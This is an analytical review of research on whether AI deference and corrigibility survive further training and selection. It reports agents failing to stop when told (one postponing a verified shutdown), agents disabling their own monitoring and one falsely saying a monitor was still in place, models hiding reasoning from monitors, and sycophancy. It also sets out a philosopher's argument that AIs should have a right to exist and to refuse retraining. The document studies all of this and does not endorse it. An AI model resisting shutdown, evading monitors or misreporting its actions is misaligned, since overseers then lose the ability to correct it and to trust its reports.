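Brennan and colleagues accept that experience can undo deference, and ask how to make deference last. In their model, an AI repeatedly chooses between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. If designers assign fixed weights to the task and the rule, a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule. If the AI instead learns from which choices humans reward in each situation, it comes to make the same trade-offs as those humans. Brennan and colleagues call this socialization. The more of this experience the AI has, the more task-only training it takes to reverse what it learned, although it can start breaking the rule well before the reversal is complete.

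Socialization in this sense resembles Gintis's account of teaching and has the same weakness, since a harmful environment socializes an AI just as effectively as a good one. Brennan and colleagues also consider an absolute prohibition that later experience cannot undo, although this also means that experience cannot correct a mistaken prohibition.

The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya rejects imposed obedience altogether in *Against Coercion* (2026). She argues that threatening an AI with deletion or retraining works only if the AI values its own survival and its designers keep a permanent advantage over it. She thinks they can't keep that advantage over a faster and more intelligent system, and that threats in the meantime teach it to pretend. She proposes a social contract that gives AIs a legal right to continued existence and ownership of their weights and computing resources. She argues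 that a secure AI would have less to gain from a risky takeover, and that other AIs would have reasons to help stop any AI that attempted one.

Sekatskaya also asks why an AI would keep a moral sense that restrained it when it could rewrite its own weights much faster than people can change their biology. She answers with a thought experiment much like the murder pill. People who care about babies would refuse a pill that made them stop caring, and an AI that truly identified with human-friendly values would likewise choose to keep them. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite lesson from the same reasoning. Both can be right, because an agent would want to keep its values whether they were good or bad.

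Such a contract might produce stable cooperation, but it would give up corrigibility. Under Sekatskaya's proposal, people could not retrain an AI without its consent, and deleting it would be a crime. The contract also depends partly on AIs needing human infrastructure, and Lo and Zhao's model shows how that need could fade. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, also proposes mutual benefit in place of obedience, but would keep AIs under governance that allows people to reverse what they do.

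### When the authority is bad

Even if developers could make obedience stable, it would be only as good as the people giving the orders. Human groups can preserve harmful customs as reliably as useful ones. Sekatskaya adds that a genuine moral agent would have a duty to disobey commands it knew to be wrong.

*Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, an essay about Anthropic's AI model, responds to a critic who thinks researchers will find fault with an AI whether or not it resists attempts to change its values. If it resists, they call it dangerous, and if it doesn't, anyone who controls it can easily make it evil. *Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous* argues that an AI that must do what its principal says, and understands that person's psychology well, could get its way by changing what the person wants. The original definition of corrigibility rules out manipulation, so such an AI would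 not count as corrigible, but training for obedience might still produce one.

Advocates of corrigibility do not usually claim that obedience is good in itself. Yudkowsky and Soares want AI to be corrigible because developers are very unlikely to get its goals right at the first attempt and will need to fix their mistakes. An AI that resisted every correction it thought wrong would also resist when it was mistaken. People admire those who defied Milgram's experimenter because they agree that the shocks were wrong, but nobody can yet check an AI's values well enough to trust its judgement in the same way.

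An AI that accepts correction also need not carry out every order. It could refuse to help with a massacre and still let its overseers shut it down. This answers part of the objection, but a bad overseer could retrain the AI until it no longer refused. Corrigibility is supposed to apply only to legitimate overseers, so its safety depends on laws and institutions that determine who is legitimate and can remove overseers who abuse their power.

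## Whether later training erodes deference in a single AI model

Laws can settle who may correct an AI model, but the model must still accept correction after further training. Brennan and colleagues calculate how long a learned rule of conduct might survive training that rewards only finished tasks. For each kind of situation in which the rule and the task conflict, their learner counts how often the situation has come up and how often finishing the task earned the reward. It then breaks the rule about as often as doing so has earned the reward.

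Suppose that the rule is to stop when the operator says so, and that people always reward the learner for stopping. The learner begins as if it had already seen the task win α times and the rule win β times, which represents its disposition before any experience. It then meets the situation n_H times among people, and after that n times in task-only training. By the end the task has won α + n times out of α + β + n_H + n, so the learner breaks the rule with probability

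(α + n)/(α + β + n_H + n)

With α = β = 1 and 1,000 occasions of human teaching, this probability is 0.1% when task-only training starts. It rises to 9% after 100 task-only occasions and 50% after 1,000, when Brennan and colleagues say the disposition has reversed.

A first violation comes far sooner, because small risks add up. If someone checks one decision on each occasion, the chance of getting through n task-only occasions without a violation is roughly

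e^(−n²/(2n_H))

which drops below one half after 37 occasions. If 100 copies of the model work at the same time and someone checks them all, it drops below one half after four.

| Memory | Occasions of human teaching | Task-only occasions until reversal | Task-only occasions until a first violation is likelier than not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Keeps everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
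| Keeps everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Fades (λ = 0.1) | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Fades (λ = 0.1) | No limit | 7 | 5 |

A hundred times as much teaching delays reversal by a factor of 100 but delays the first violation by a factor of only about nine. Extra teaching therefore works well to keep a model mostly obedient but is a poor safeguard against a single serious failure.

The last two rows of the table describe a learner that forgets. Each occasion moves its probability of breaking the rule a fixed fraction λ of the way towards whichever choice was just rewarded. If λ is 0.1, the probability after n task-only occasions is at least 1 − 0.9^n, which passes one half at the seventh occasion even if the learner had never broken the rule before. Deference in such a learner lasts only while people keep teaching it, much like the altruistic norm in Gintis's model.

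These figures count only occasions when the task conflicts with the rule, because the learner treats each kind of situation separately. A real neural network stores everything it learns in the same weights, so training in one kind of situation can change its behaviour in others. The learner also has only two options and cannot ask the operator what to do. The model leaves out agents that deceive their graders.

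### Rehearsal and fixed prohibitions

Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks in an artificial environment of 144 situations. The situations differed in how much was at stake in the task and in the rule, and in 60 of them people never rewarded breaking the rule. Each network went through every situation about 139 times with rewards from people, and then about 21 times in training that always rewarded doing the task.

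One network learned to predict which action would earn the reward, and kept rehearsing examples from its whole history. At the end it broke the rule 12% of the time in those 60 situations, close to the formula's 14%. The same kind of network without rehearsal broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four task-only occasions per situation.

Other networks learned by reinforcement to repeat whatever had earned them a reward, which is closer to how developers train agents. With rehearsal, these networks kept following the rule every time, but without rehearsal they broke it every time after about ten occasions. Rehearsal helped less when the stakes were unfamiliar. Before any task-only training, Brennan and colleagues offered the networks tasks worth twice as much as any they had met. The reinforcement networks had always followed the rule until then, but now they broke it 69% of the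 time with rehearsal and 83% without. The predicting networks broke it less than 10% of the time.

A designer could instead try to make a rule so firm that no experience can change it. In the model, this means raising β, but only an infinite β, which is a true prohibition, never fails. After 100 occasions of human teaching, a learner with β = 1 takes 100 task-only occasions to reverse, and a first violation becomes likely after 12. With β = 10,000, these figures rise to about 10,100 and 119.

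Being almost certain that a rule has no exceptions does not give the same protection. A learner that starts out 99% sure of this very rarely breaks the rule while people are teaching it. But the first reward for breaking the rule proves an exception exists, and from then on the learner keeps following the rule no longer than one that never had this belief.

A prohibition is dangerous if the designer is wrong about the rule. Suppose people want the rule broken in 5% of cases and discard every copy that makes the wrong choice. A lineage with a fixed prohibition then dies out, on average, after 20 situations where the rule applies. Brennan and colleagues therefore recommend prohibitions only where designers are sure that people will never want an exception. Stopping for a verified operator seems a good candidate, since people will seldom want a machine to ignore them. But Brennan and colleagues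 note that telling a model never to do something counts as a prohibition in their sense only if the model never does it, and developers have no obvious way to guarantee that through later training.

### What language models keep from early training

Language models carry dispositions over from their earliest training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They varied only the material about AI used in pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced tempting situations and behaved well.

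The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios. In one scenario, the model was designing its successor and had to choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model also trained on the extra documents. On questions with no matching documents, the rates were 40% and 6%, so the second model had not just memorized answers.

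Both models then went through identical post-training, on about two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When a prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the extra documents chose badly 9% of the time and the other 34%. Tice and colleagues report that the difference also persisted after further fine-tuning on harmless data. The extra documents didn't protect against training on harmful examples, though, and the team did not test reinforcement learning on tasks, the kind of later training most likely to erode deference.

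Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, models that got them late chose badly 15% of the time, compared with 13% for models that got them from the start. A model may therefore not need the long training in good conduct that a child seems to need, provided it gets the documents before post-training.

Research by Ji and colleagues (2025) appears to point the other way. They argue that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to move a model back towards what it learned in pretraining. According to the explanation of this argument in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), each body of training data influences the model in proportion to its size, and pretraining uses vastly more text than is used to teach safe conduct. When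 later training disturbs the balance between the two, the pretraining data therefore has the greater effect.

The two findings are compatible. If models revert to what they learned in pretraining, deference that developers add afterwards is fragile, but deference already present in the pretraining text should last. The counting model has a similar implication, because a rule in that model is harder to change when more earlier experience supports it.

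Bach and colleagues tested whether models spring back toward their pretrained state by fine-tuning two models on 3,000 harmless examples of following instructions. The success rate of attempts to get harmful answers rose from 2% to 13% for one model and from 3% to 10% for the other. When the examples were ones that caused the largest changes to the weights, the rates reached 18% and 15%, and the models ended up closer to their pretrained state. Examples with a moderate effect on the weights led to rates of only 6% and 5%. The most damaging examples were often questions with very short answers, which clashed with the models' wordy style, so some of the apparent loss of principle may begin as a change of format.

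### Which kinds of later training do damage

Developers adapt a model to a task mainly through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked answers, or reinforcement learning, in which it tries its own answers and is rewarded for the right ones. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on mathematics and programming problems, using four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. It measured 15 aspects of behavior before and after training, including truthfulness, refusal of harmful requests, sycophancy and corrigibility.

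Supervised fine-tuning moved these measures by an average of 4.96 percentage points, and reinforcement learning by 1.53, counting changes in either direction. Supervised fine-tuning produced about as many improvements as losses, and the group of measures that includes corrigibility was among those it changed most. Elcock and colleagues roughly halved the drift by penalizing the model for moving away from its original answers, which has some of the same effect as rehearsal.

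The result for reinforcement learning is encouraging because that method is the main concern in theories of erosion. The counting model would also predict this result, since finishing a mathematics problem hardly ever conflicts with accepting correction. Agents that work for hours on a company's computers face that conflict much more often. A program could also check every answer in this experiment, whereas Elcock and colleagues cite other work in which exploitable rewards led to deception and broader misconduct.

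How long training continues also matters. Researchers discovered in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws may start giving hostile or power-seeking answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open models and found the effect consistently in only two. In the models that showed it, the effect appeared late, after they had mostly learned the task. Schreiber and Goldstein avoided it by stopping training just before that point, and still kept an average of 93% of the improvement on the task.

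This is less reassuring because both consistently affected models had more than 200 billion parameters, so the problem may be worse in the large models that matter most. Elcock and colleagues also doubt that stopping training early would prevent the drift they found, since much of it had already happened by the time a model had learned the task. The two studies trained models on very different material, so early stopping may work for a hidden flaw in the data but not for ordinary fine-tuning.

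Some apparent effects disappear under better controls. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one model alternately on risky and sensible financial advice. The risky advice corrupted the model, which then seemed to recover within 40 sensible examples and to resist a second attempt to corrupt it. Such resistance would have been striking evidence that a disposition can persist through later training. But the sensible answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could corrupt the model again. They tested only one model in detail, but other studies of persistence could have the same flaw.

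### Refusing users is not the same as accepting correction

Most of these experiments measure general safety, and only a small part of that is deference. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison is disobeying its user. It may be deferring to its developer's rule, or it may have learned to avoid the subject. If fine-tuning makes it answer, it has become more obedient to its user and less obedient to its developer. To test deference itself, an experiment has to check whether the model gives way to a legitimate overseer when it has a reason to carry on.

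In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took records of AI agents doing programming work, inserted a shutdown instruction at various points, and watched what the agent did next. They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections, with six versions of the instruction at ten positions each, for 63,000 tests in total. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that the instruction came from their trusted operator.

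Agents failed to stop in 0.8% of tests in one collection, 1.4% in another and 3.6% in the third. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 failed in no more than 0.3% of tests in any collection. The results for the hardest collection, a set of command-line tasks, show how much the signature mattered. The last column covers tests in which the researchers hid a false instruction to stop inside a file or search result that the agent read while working.

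| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped for a false instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

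When instructions to stop had no signature, Gemini complied far more often than Fable 5. But Gemini also stopped for most of the false instructions, so it seems to have been obeying almost anyone. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the false instructions and always stopped once it could check the source, which suggests that its earlier failures to stop came mostly from uncertainty about who sent the instructions. A low rate of resistance is therefore a good sign only if the model can also distinguish its overseer from other people.

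Doubt does not explain all the failures, since in the collection based on real developers' conversations, 61% came after the agent had checked the signature and found it genuine. In about a quarter of the failures there, the agent's stated reason was that the task came first. Kimi confirmed one scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". When the instruction mentioned that the agent had nearly used up its budget, some agents took this as a reason to hurry. In the two collections of benchmark tasks, most agents that failed to stop kept working without refusing or asking for more time.

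Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this behaviour from training that rewards finished work. But Biyani and colleagues tested finished models and did not compare the same model before and after such training, so their results show how much deference a model has but not whether it has lost any. The stated reasons may also not be the real ones. An agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score.

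Some failures to defer come from forgetting instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its models working on long tasks sometimes took unwanted actions without permission in pursuit of the user's goal. The company found that the models became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on. Training them to remember better kept them within their instructions for longer. Some agents may therefore need reminders of their instructions more than they need discipline.

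### Deferring to the wrong instruction or the wrong person

An agent can also weaken human control by obeying too literally. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had interfered with the monitoring of their own work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team because it had earlier been told not to send messages during a search. The other, while moving a program to a new system, removed its monitor to make the program match a reference version, then falsely told the user that the monitor was still there. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that both cases arose in internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not rank them among its most severe.

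Both agents had considered whether they should preserve the safeguards and decided that a routine instruction allowed them not to. They deferred to a narrow instruction, but in a way that defeated a more important one. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but said that it had no satisfying explanation. The false denial is hard to reconcile with that suggestion, unless the agent had lost track of what it had done. Two cases among an unknown number of tasks are not enough to show whether such behaviour is becoming more common.

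Sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees, is a more familiar way of deferring to the wrong party. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models whether hotel reviews were genuine, then told each model it was wrong regardless of its answer. The models dropped a correct answer in 13% to 27.5% of trials, on average about three times as often as they corrected a mistake. Even asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers.

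The models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well behind current ones. The task was also very hard. Their first answers were right only about 60% of the time, and a person with so little to go on might reasonably change his mind if contradicted. But the user had offered no evidence, and the models' accuracy fell by six points.

The same training could produce both corrigibility and sycophancy. If developers reward a model whenever it gives way to an objection, the model may learn to give way to anyone about anything. Corrigibility is narrower, since a model can let its overseers stop it and still tell them they are mistaken. Training for corrigibility therefore needs examples in which the model keeps to a true answer under pressure, as well as examples in which it stops when told.

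### Obedient, or only watched?

These tests would matter little if models deferred only because they detected that they were being tested. To find out whether a model has internalized deference, researchers need to test it in a situation that it classifies as unobserved, comparable to the one Milgram created when his experimenter left the room.

Biyani and colleagues checked how realistic their tests were by asking two other AI models to estimate the chance that each record came from an evaluation. For the benchmark tasks, the average estimate was about 95% or more once the record included the shutdown request. For the tests based on real developers' conversations, it was 79%, close to the 81% for records of genuine use. Agents failed to stop more often in these realistic tests than in one of the benchmark collections and less often than in the other, and four of the seven models always stopped.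 These results give no sign that models behave well only when the test is obvious. However, the collections differed in other ways, and the tested models may have detected cues that the two judging models missed.

A second approach, suggested by Brennan and colleagues, is to make the task more and more valuable while keeping the rule and the harm from breaking it the same. If violations become more frequent, the model is weighing the rule against the task and will break the rule for a high enough reward, whereas a flat rate means the model is treating the rule as a limit. The formula for internalization in Gavrilets and Richerson's model distinguishes partial from complete internalization in the same way.

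Researchers can also look inside a model, which they can't easily do with a person. Elcock and colleagues identified patterns of internal activity that distinguish corrigible answers from incorrigible ones, and similar patterns for six other traits. Supervised fine-tuning blurred these distinctions, reinforcement learning mostly preserved them, and the internal changes closely tracked the changes in behaviour. On some measures, behaviour drifted and then partly recovered during training, while the internal activity kept moving away from its starting point. A model that seems to have returned to its old behaviour may therefore be producing it in a different way. These patterns still can't reveal a motive, since a model that defers out of respect for its overseer might look the same inside as one that defers to pass a test.

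The reasoning that many models write out before they act is another source of evidence, since an agent may mention there that it suspects a test. This evidence may be getting less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but also that Astra-class models could hide things from monitors of their written reasoning when testers told them to.

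A capable model has good reason to suspect a test almost anywhere. An experiment on erosion would have to keep that suspicion constant, but not eliminate it. Researchers could measure how readily one model stops in realistic conversations, train it for a long time on tasks where stopping forfeits the reward, and then repeat the measurement at several levels of stakes. Brennan and colleagues have proposed roughly this experiment on an open language model, with and without rehearsal of earlier training. Biyani and colleagues' method could supply the shutdown tests.

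## Deference in populations of AI agents

According to Lo and Zhao, OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. When agents work in such large numbers, their deference depends on more than each agent's training. Agents read one another's messages, users copy what works for other users, and companies expand some lineages and drop others. In humans, competition between groups may have preserved deference even though selection within each group worked against it. Selection among AI agents could also preserve deference, but only if it gives deferential agents a benefit that other agents do not get.

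### What spreads and how it varies

Evolution by selection requires inherited traits that vary and a reason why some variants spread faster than others. Lo and Zhao treat an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power running one copy of a model, as the individual, and one cycle of training and deployment, which takes from a few months to a year, as a generation. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) tracks written principles that agents carry with them and revise. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tracks the choices of users, who pick a model and tell it how to behave.

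| Study | What spreads | Where new versions come from | What makes a version spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lo and Zhao | The behaviour that all copies in a lineage share | New rounds of training | Earning resources, and recovering after failures |
| Chassang | An agent's written principles | Agents' revisions of their own principles | Investment in expansion |
| Willis and colleagues | A user's choice of model and instruction | Occasional random switches | Payoffs that other users notice |

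Trained deference varies almost entirely between lineages, but written principles can also vary within a lineage. In each of Chassang's simulations, all the agents ran on the same model and started with the same principles, which they then rewrote for themselves. Selection can therefore also act within a lineage once agents keep notes that affect their behaviour.

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) extends Price's equation to companies that use AI agents, with a separate term for selection among the agents inside a company. As in the two-group example, companies with deferential agents might prosper while deferential agents became a smaller share of the agents inside each company.

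### Breeding or natural selection?

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the journal PNAS that AI systems may soon evolve in the Darwinian sense. Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They expect such evolution to be fast because, as a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains, AI systems could pass on traits acquired during use and improve by design instead of relying on chance mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria that pick up resistance genes from other lineages. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude that people must keep complete, centralized control over how AI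 systems reproduce.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the danger is much further away. He and Simon Friederich had already argued that AI development resembles animal domestication more than evolution in the wild. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he writes that selection does not by itself make AIs selfish, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In *What Does AI Want?*, he adds that a moth's false eyespots count as deception because they help its genes spread. In his view, a deployed language model only appears to deceive, because it gains no such advantage from deceiving anyone.

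In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoke the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that the same principle has blocked useful technologies such as nuclear power. Müller et al. also argue that developers will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, since nobody will understand their internal workings. Boudry answers that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

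Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They disagree mostly about how close uncontrolled evolution is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until someone defines measurable thresholds. The distinction may also be too coarse, because a company can control every copy of its model's weights while its agents pass each other instructions that nobody at the company has read. In addition, a model that looks safe in tests is more likely to have successors, so deception can affect which lineages last even if no deployed copy benefits from it.

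### Small groups and large ones

Willis and colleagues directly tested whether competition between groups of AI agents can preserve cooperation. They simulated 512 users, each with an assistant based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Each user asked for either a "collective" strategy, meant to benefit the group, or a "selfish" one. The models had written the strategies in advance, first in words and then as code.

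The assistants then played 20-round games in random groups of 4 or 64. In the public goods game, contributions doubled in value and everyone shared them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone received a benefit only if at least half the group contributed. In the third game, players harvested a shared resource that grew back if they limited their harvest. Each user then compared payoffs with another user and was more likely to copy the other's model and attitude if the other had earned more. This continued for 2,000 generations.

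| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare here is scaled from 0% (the worst possible total payoff) to 100% (the best). Selfish strategies dominated all three games in groups of 64, but collective strategies stayed common in two of the games when groups had only four members.

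Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection explains the difference. If half of all users choose the collective attitude, one in 16 random groups of four consists entirely of collective assistants, and such groups do very well. A random group of 64 would almost never consist entirely of collective assistants. F_ST, the share of variation that lies between groups, is 25% for random groups of four and only 1.6% for random groups of 64.

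Even an F_ST of 25% would be too low for assistants that always contributed to survive. In the public goods game, a contributor gives up 1 unit and the group gains 2, so by the rule for the two-group example, F_ST would have to exceed 50%. The collective strategies probably lasted partly because they were conditional. On average, Gemini's behaved most like a player who contributes only if all three others did so in the previous round. In the shared-resource game, Gemini's collective strategies made up 43 of the 56 percentage points that survived. These strategies were rather cautious about cooperating, holding back in only 33% of test situations, compared with 51% for Claude's and 67% for GPT's.

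The selfish assistants were obeying their users, who had asked for selfish strategies. Even if every assistant defers to its own user, together they can ruin a resource that their users share. However, these assistants could not talk, choose their partners or punish anyone, and human cooperation depends heavily on all three.

### Sharing beer with humans

Chassang's agents can choose their partners, but what they give away leaves the group. Each agent runs a farm that grows either barley or hops. In every round, the agents plant a crop, and each barley farm meets a random hops farm. If both agree to trade, they make beer. Each then decides how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Some farms die each round, and the surviving farms gain new ones in proportion to what they invested. A new farm inherits its parent's written principles, which Chassang calls a constitution.

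A farm that sends beer to humans grows more slowly and gets nothing back. Altruistic punishment in humans can spread because it helps the punisher's own group, but a population of farms gains nothing from sharing with humans, even if every farm does it. The only thing that can hold selfish farms back is other farms refusing to trade with them.

Chassang compares four constitutions. Altruistic farms send half their beer to humans and trade with anyone. Selfish farms trade just as often but invest twice as much, so they take over.

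A first-order enforcer also shares half, but refuses partners who do not share. Refusal works against selfish farms while nearly all farms enforce the rule. But a farm that shares and trades with anybody does as well as an enforcer, and better once there are selfish partners to trade with. Such lenient farms can become common, and selfish farms then find partners again. Requiring partners to be enforcers too creates the same problem one level up, because farms can drop the highest requirement without penalty. This is the second-order free-rider problem from the models of human punishment.

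A recursive enforcer refuses anyone whose constitution lacks its own rules, including this one. Dropping any part of the constitution now means losing partners. If selfish farms make up a share u of the population and enforcers send a share s of their beer to humans, the average amounts invested are

enforcers: (1 − s)(1 − u)

selfish farms: u

Enforcers grow faster only while u is below (1 − s)/(2 − s), which is one third when they share half their beer. Recursive enforcement can therefore resist a few invaders, just as a common norm resists a few violators in the threshold model of conformity. But the two sides are unequal. A third of the farms must turn selfish to tip a population of enforcers, while two thirds must become enforcers to tip a selfish one. If mutations keep occurring but are very rare, the population spends a fraction

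(1 − s)^(N−1) / (1 + (1 − s)^(N−1))

of its time in the state where all N farms are enforcers. For ten farms that share half, this is about 0.2%.

The formula describes what happens over an extremely long run. In a population of 100 enforcers, a single selfish farm would have about a four in a billion billion chance of taking over. Recursive enforcement could therefore last in practice if constitutions hardly ever changed, but frequent changes are the greater danger.

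In the theory, a pragmatic enforcer avoids the disadvantage of being in a minority by trading with everyone and keeping all its beer until its own kind is common. It then starts refusing to trade with outsiders, but shares its beer only when its majority is large enough to absorb the loss from sharing. If the maximum share is one half, that majority must be at least two thirds. Pragmatic enforcers never grow more slowly than selfish farms, and if mutations are rare, the population spends at least half its time in the all-pragmatic state.

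Chassang then let language-model agents play the game. Each run lasted 100 rounds and had 100 farms, all using OpenAI's gpt-6-luna and starting with the same constitution. In every round, 40 farms died, each farm had a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one of its principles from scratch, and all farms revised their constitutions. The results are averages of ten runs.

| Constitution at the start | Resists a few invaders in theory | Favoured in theory if mutations continue | Share of beer sent to humans | Total beer sent to humans | Trades completed |
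| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altruist | No | No | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| First-order enforcer | No | No | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Recursive enforcer | Yes | No | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | Yes | Yes | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

Under all four constitutions, farms were supposed to share half their beer, at least in good conditions, but sharing did not stay near that level under any of them. The averages are roughly what farms would have produced by sharing fully for the first 28, 43, 53 and 66 rounds and then stopping, although the real decline was gradual. By the last 20 rounds, populations that had started with any of the first three constitutions sent about 6% of their beer to humans. Sharing stayed higher under pragmatic enforcement than under the other two kinds throughout, but it declined there too.

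Recursive enforcers gave humans hardly more beer than first-order enforcers did, because they refused so many trades that they produced less. Pragmatic enforcers' advantage in total beer is only just statistically significant. It also appeared with two weaker models, though Chassang ran each version only once for one of them.

The promises to humans mostly eroded without any agent openly rejecting them. Each agent's only memory was a constitution of at most ten short principles, so notes on which seeds grew best gradually displaced or weakened the promises. Developers might prevent some of this erosion by keeping the promises where agents could not edit them. Refusals to trade lasted longer than generosity to humans. The agents kept excluding one another after exclusion had largely stopped serving its purpose, much as people can go on enforcing a custom that benefits nobody.

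Pragmatic enforcement works better for gifts than for corrigibility. If agents share less when their partners are selfish, people lose some beer. But an agent that accepted shutdown only while most other agents did would resist when its overseers most needed to stop it.

### When people return the favour

Humans in Chassang's game never reward the farms that feed them. Lo and Zhao's model adds such rewards and specifies how large and well aimed they must be. Suppose that serving humans uses up a fraction c of an AI instance's resources. Humans reward aligned instances with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s, so s measures how well they tell the two apart. The reward is worth a fraction B of what an instance normally earns. Selection favours full alignment if

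rB ≥ c, where r = 2s − 1

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule for kin selection, with the accuracy of human rewards in place of relatedness. If service uses 10% of an instance's resources and humans judge correctly 90% of the time, a reward of 12.5% is enough. If they judge correctly only 60% of the time, the reward must be 50%, and at 50% accuracy no reward is large enough.

Even without regular rewards, selection can favour some alignment if humans restore AI systems after failures. Copies of a model may also share infrastructure, so one failure can strike them all. A lineage that has served humans some of the time is then better placed to recover, and the service acts as insurance. Let p be the chance of such a failure in each cycle, h_H the help that humans can give afterwards and h_A the lineage's own ability to recover. Selection favours no alignment at all unless both of these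 hold:

s > ((1 − p)c + p)/((1 − p)c + 2p)

h_A/h_H < p/((1 − p)c)

The first threshold applies even to AIs that cannot restore themselves, and the second applies even when humans judge perfectly. If failures occur in 2% of cycles and service uses 10% of resources, humans must judge correctly more than 85.5% of the time, and the lineage's own capacity must stay below about a fifth of what humans provide. Even when both conditions are met, at most 20% of the lineage's behaviour is aligned.

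AI lineages could cross the second threshold by investing in their own recovery, or just by multiplying, because a fixed amount of human help would then be spread over more instances. With these figures, a lineage whose own capacity was 5% of the human help available to each instance would reach the threshold after slightly more than quadrupling in number.

Human judgement can also decay, because people can leave the checking to others. In Lo and Zhao's model, the people who check die out if everyone benefits equally from aligned AI. If those who check keep some of the benefit for themselves, they can persist, but only if there are enough of them at the start. When few people check, selection favours unaligned AI, so checking benefits no one.

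This part of the argument depends on treating careful checking as an inherited trait that spreads through differences in population growth. Real people can pay inspectors out of taxes or pass laws that require testing, and a company that buys AI services has its own reasons to check them. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the result, but inspectors depend on public support, which may weaken if nothing seems to go wrong.

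If people stop distinguishing between AI systems altogether, alignment can erode quickly in evolutionary terms. When service uses up 5% of resources, the size of a fully aligned lineage relative to a self-directed one falls to about 8% of its starting value over 50 cycles, or roughly one human generation. Selection causes this decline even if nobody retrains any model to be less deferential.

### Selection for looking aligned

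Rewards and penalties depend on what evaluators can see, so they may favour systems that only look aligned. Lo and Zhao illustrate this with four types of AI. A compliant type gives up 10% of its growth to serve humans, a self-directed type serves only itself, a third type gives up 15% to appear aligned, and a fourth gives up 20% to escape human control. Evaluators misjudge the compliant and self-directed types 10% of the time, and any AI they classify as self-directed loses part of its growth.

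If this penalty is below about 12%, the self-directed type grows fastest. Between 12% and 56%, the compliant type does. Above 56%, the type that only appears aligned grows fastest, because evaluators sometimes punish honest systems by mistake but never catch the pretenders. Harsher penalties therefore help only if evaluators rarely punish honest systems or if pretending is hard.

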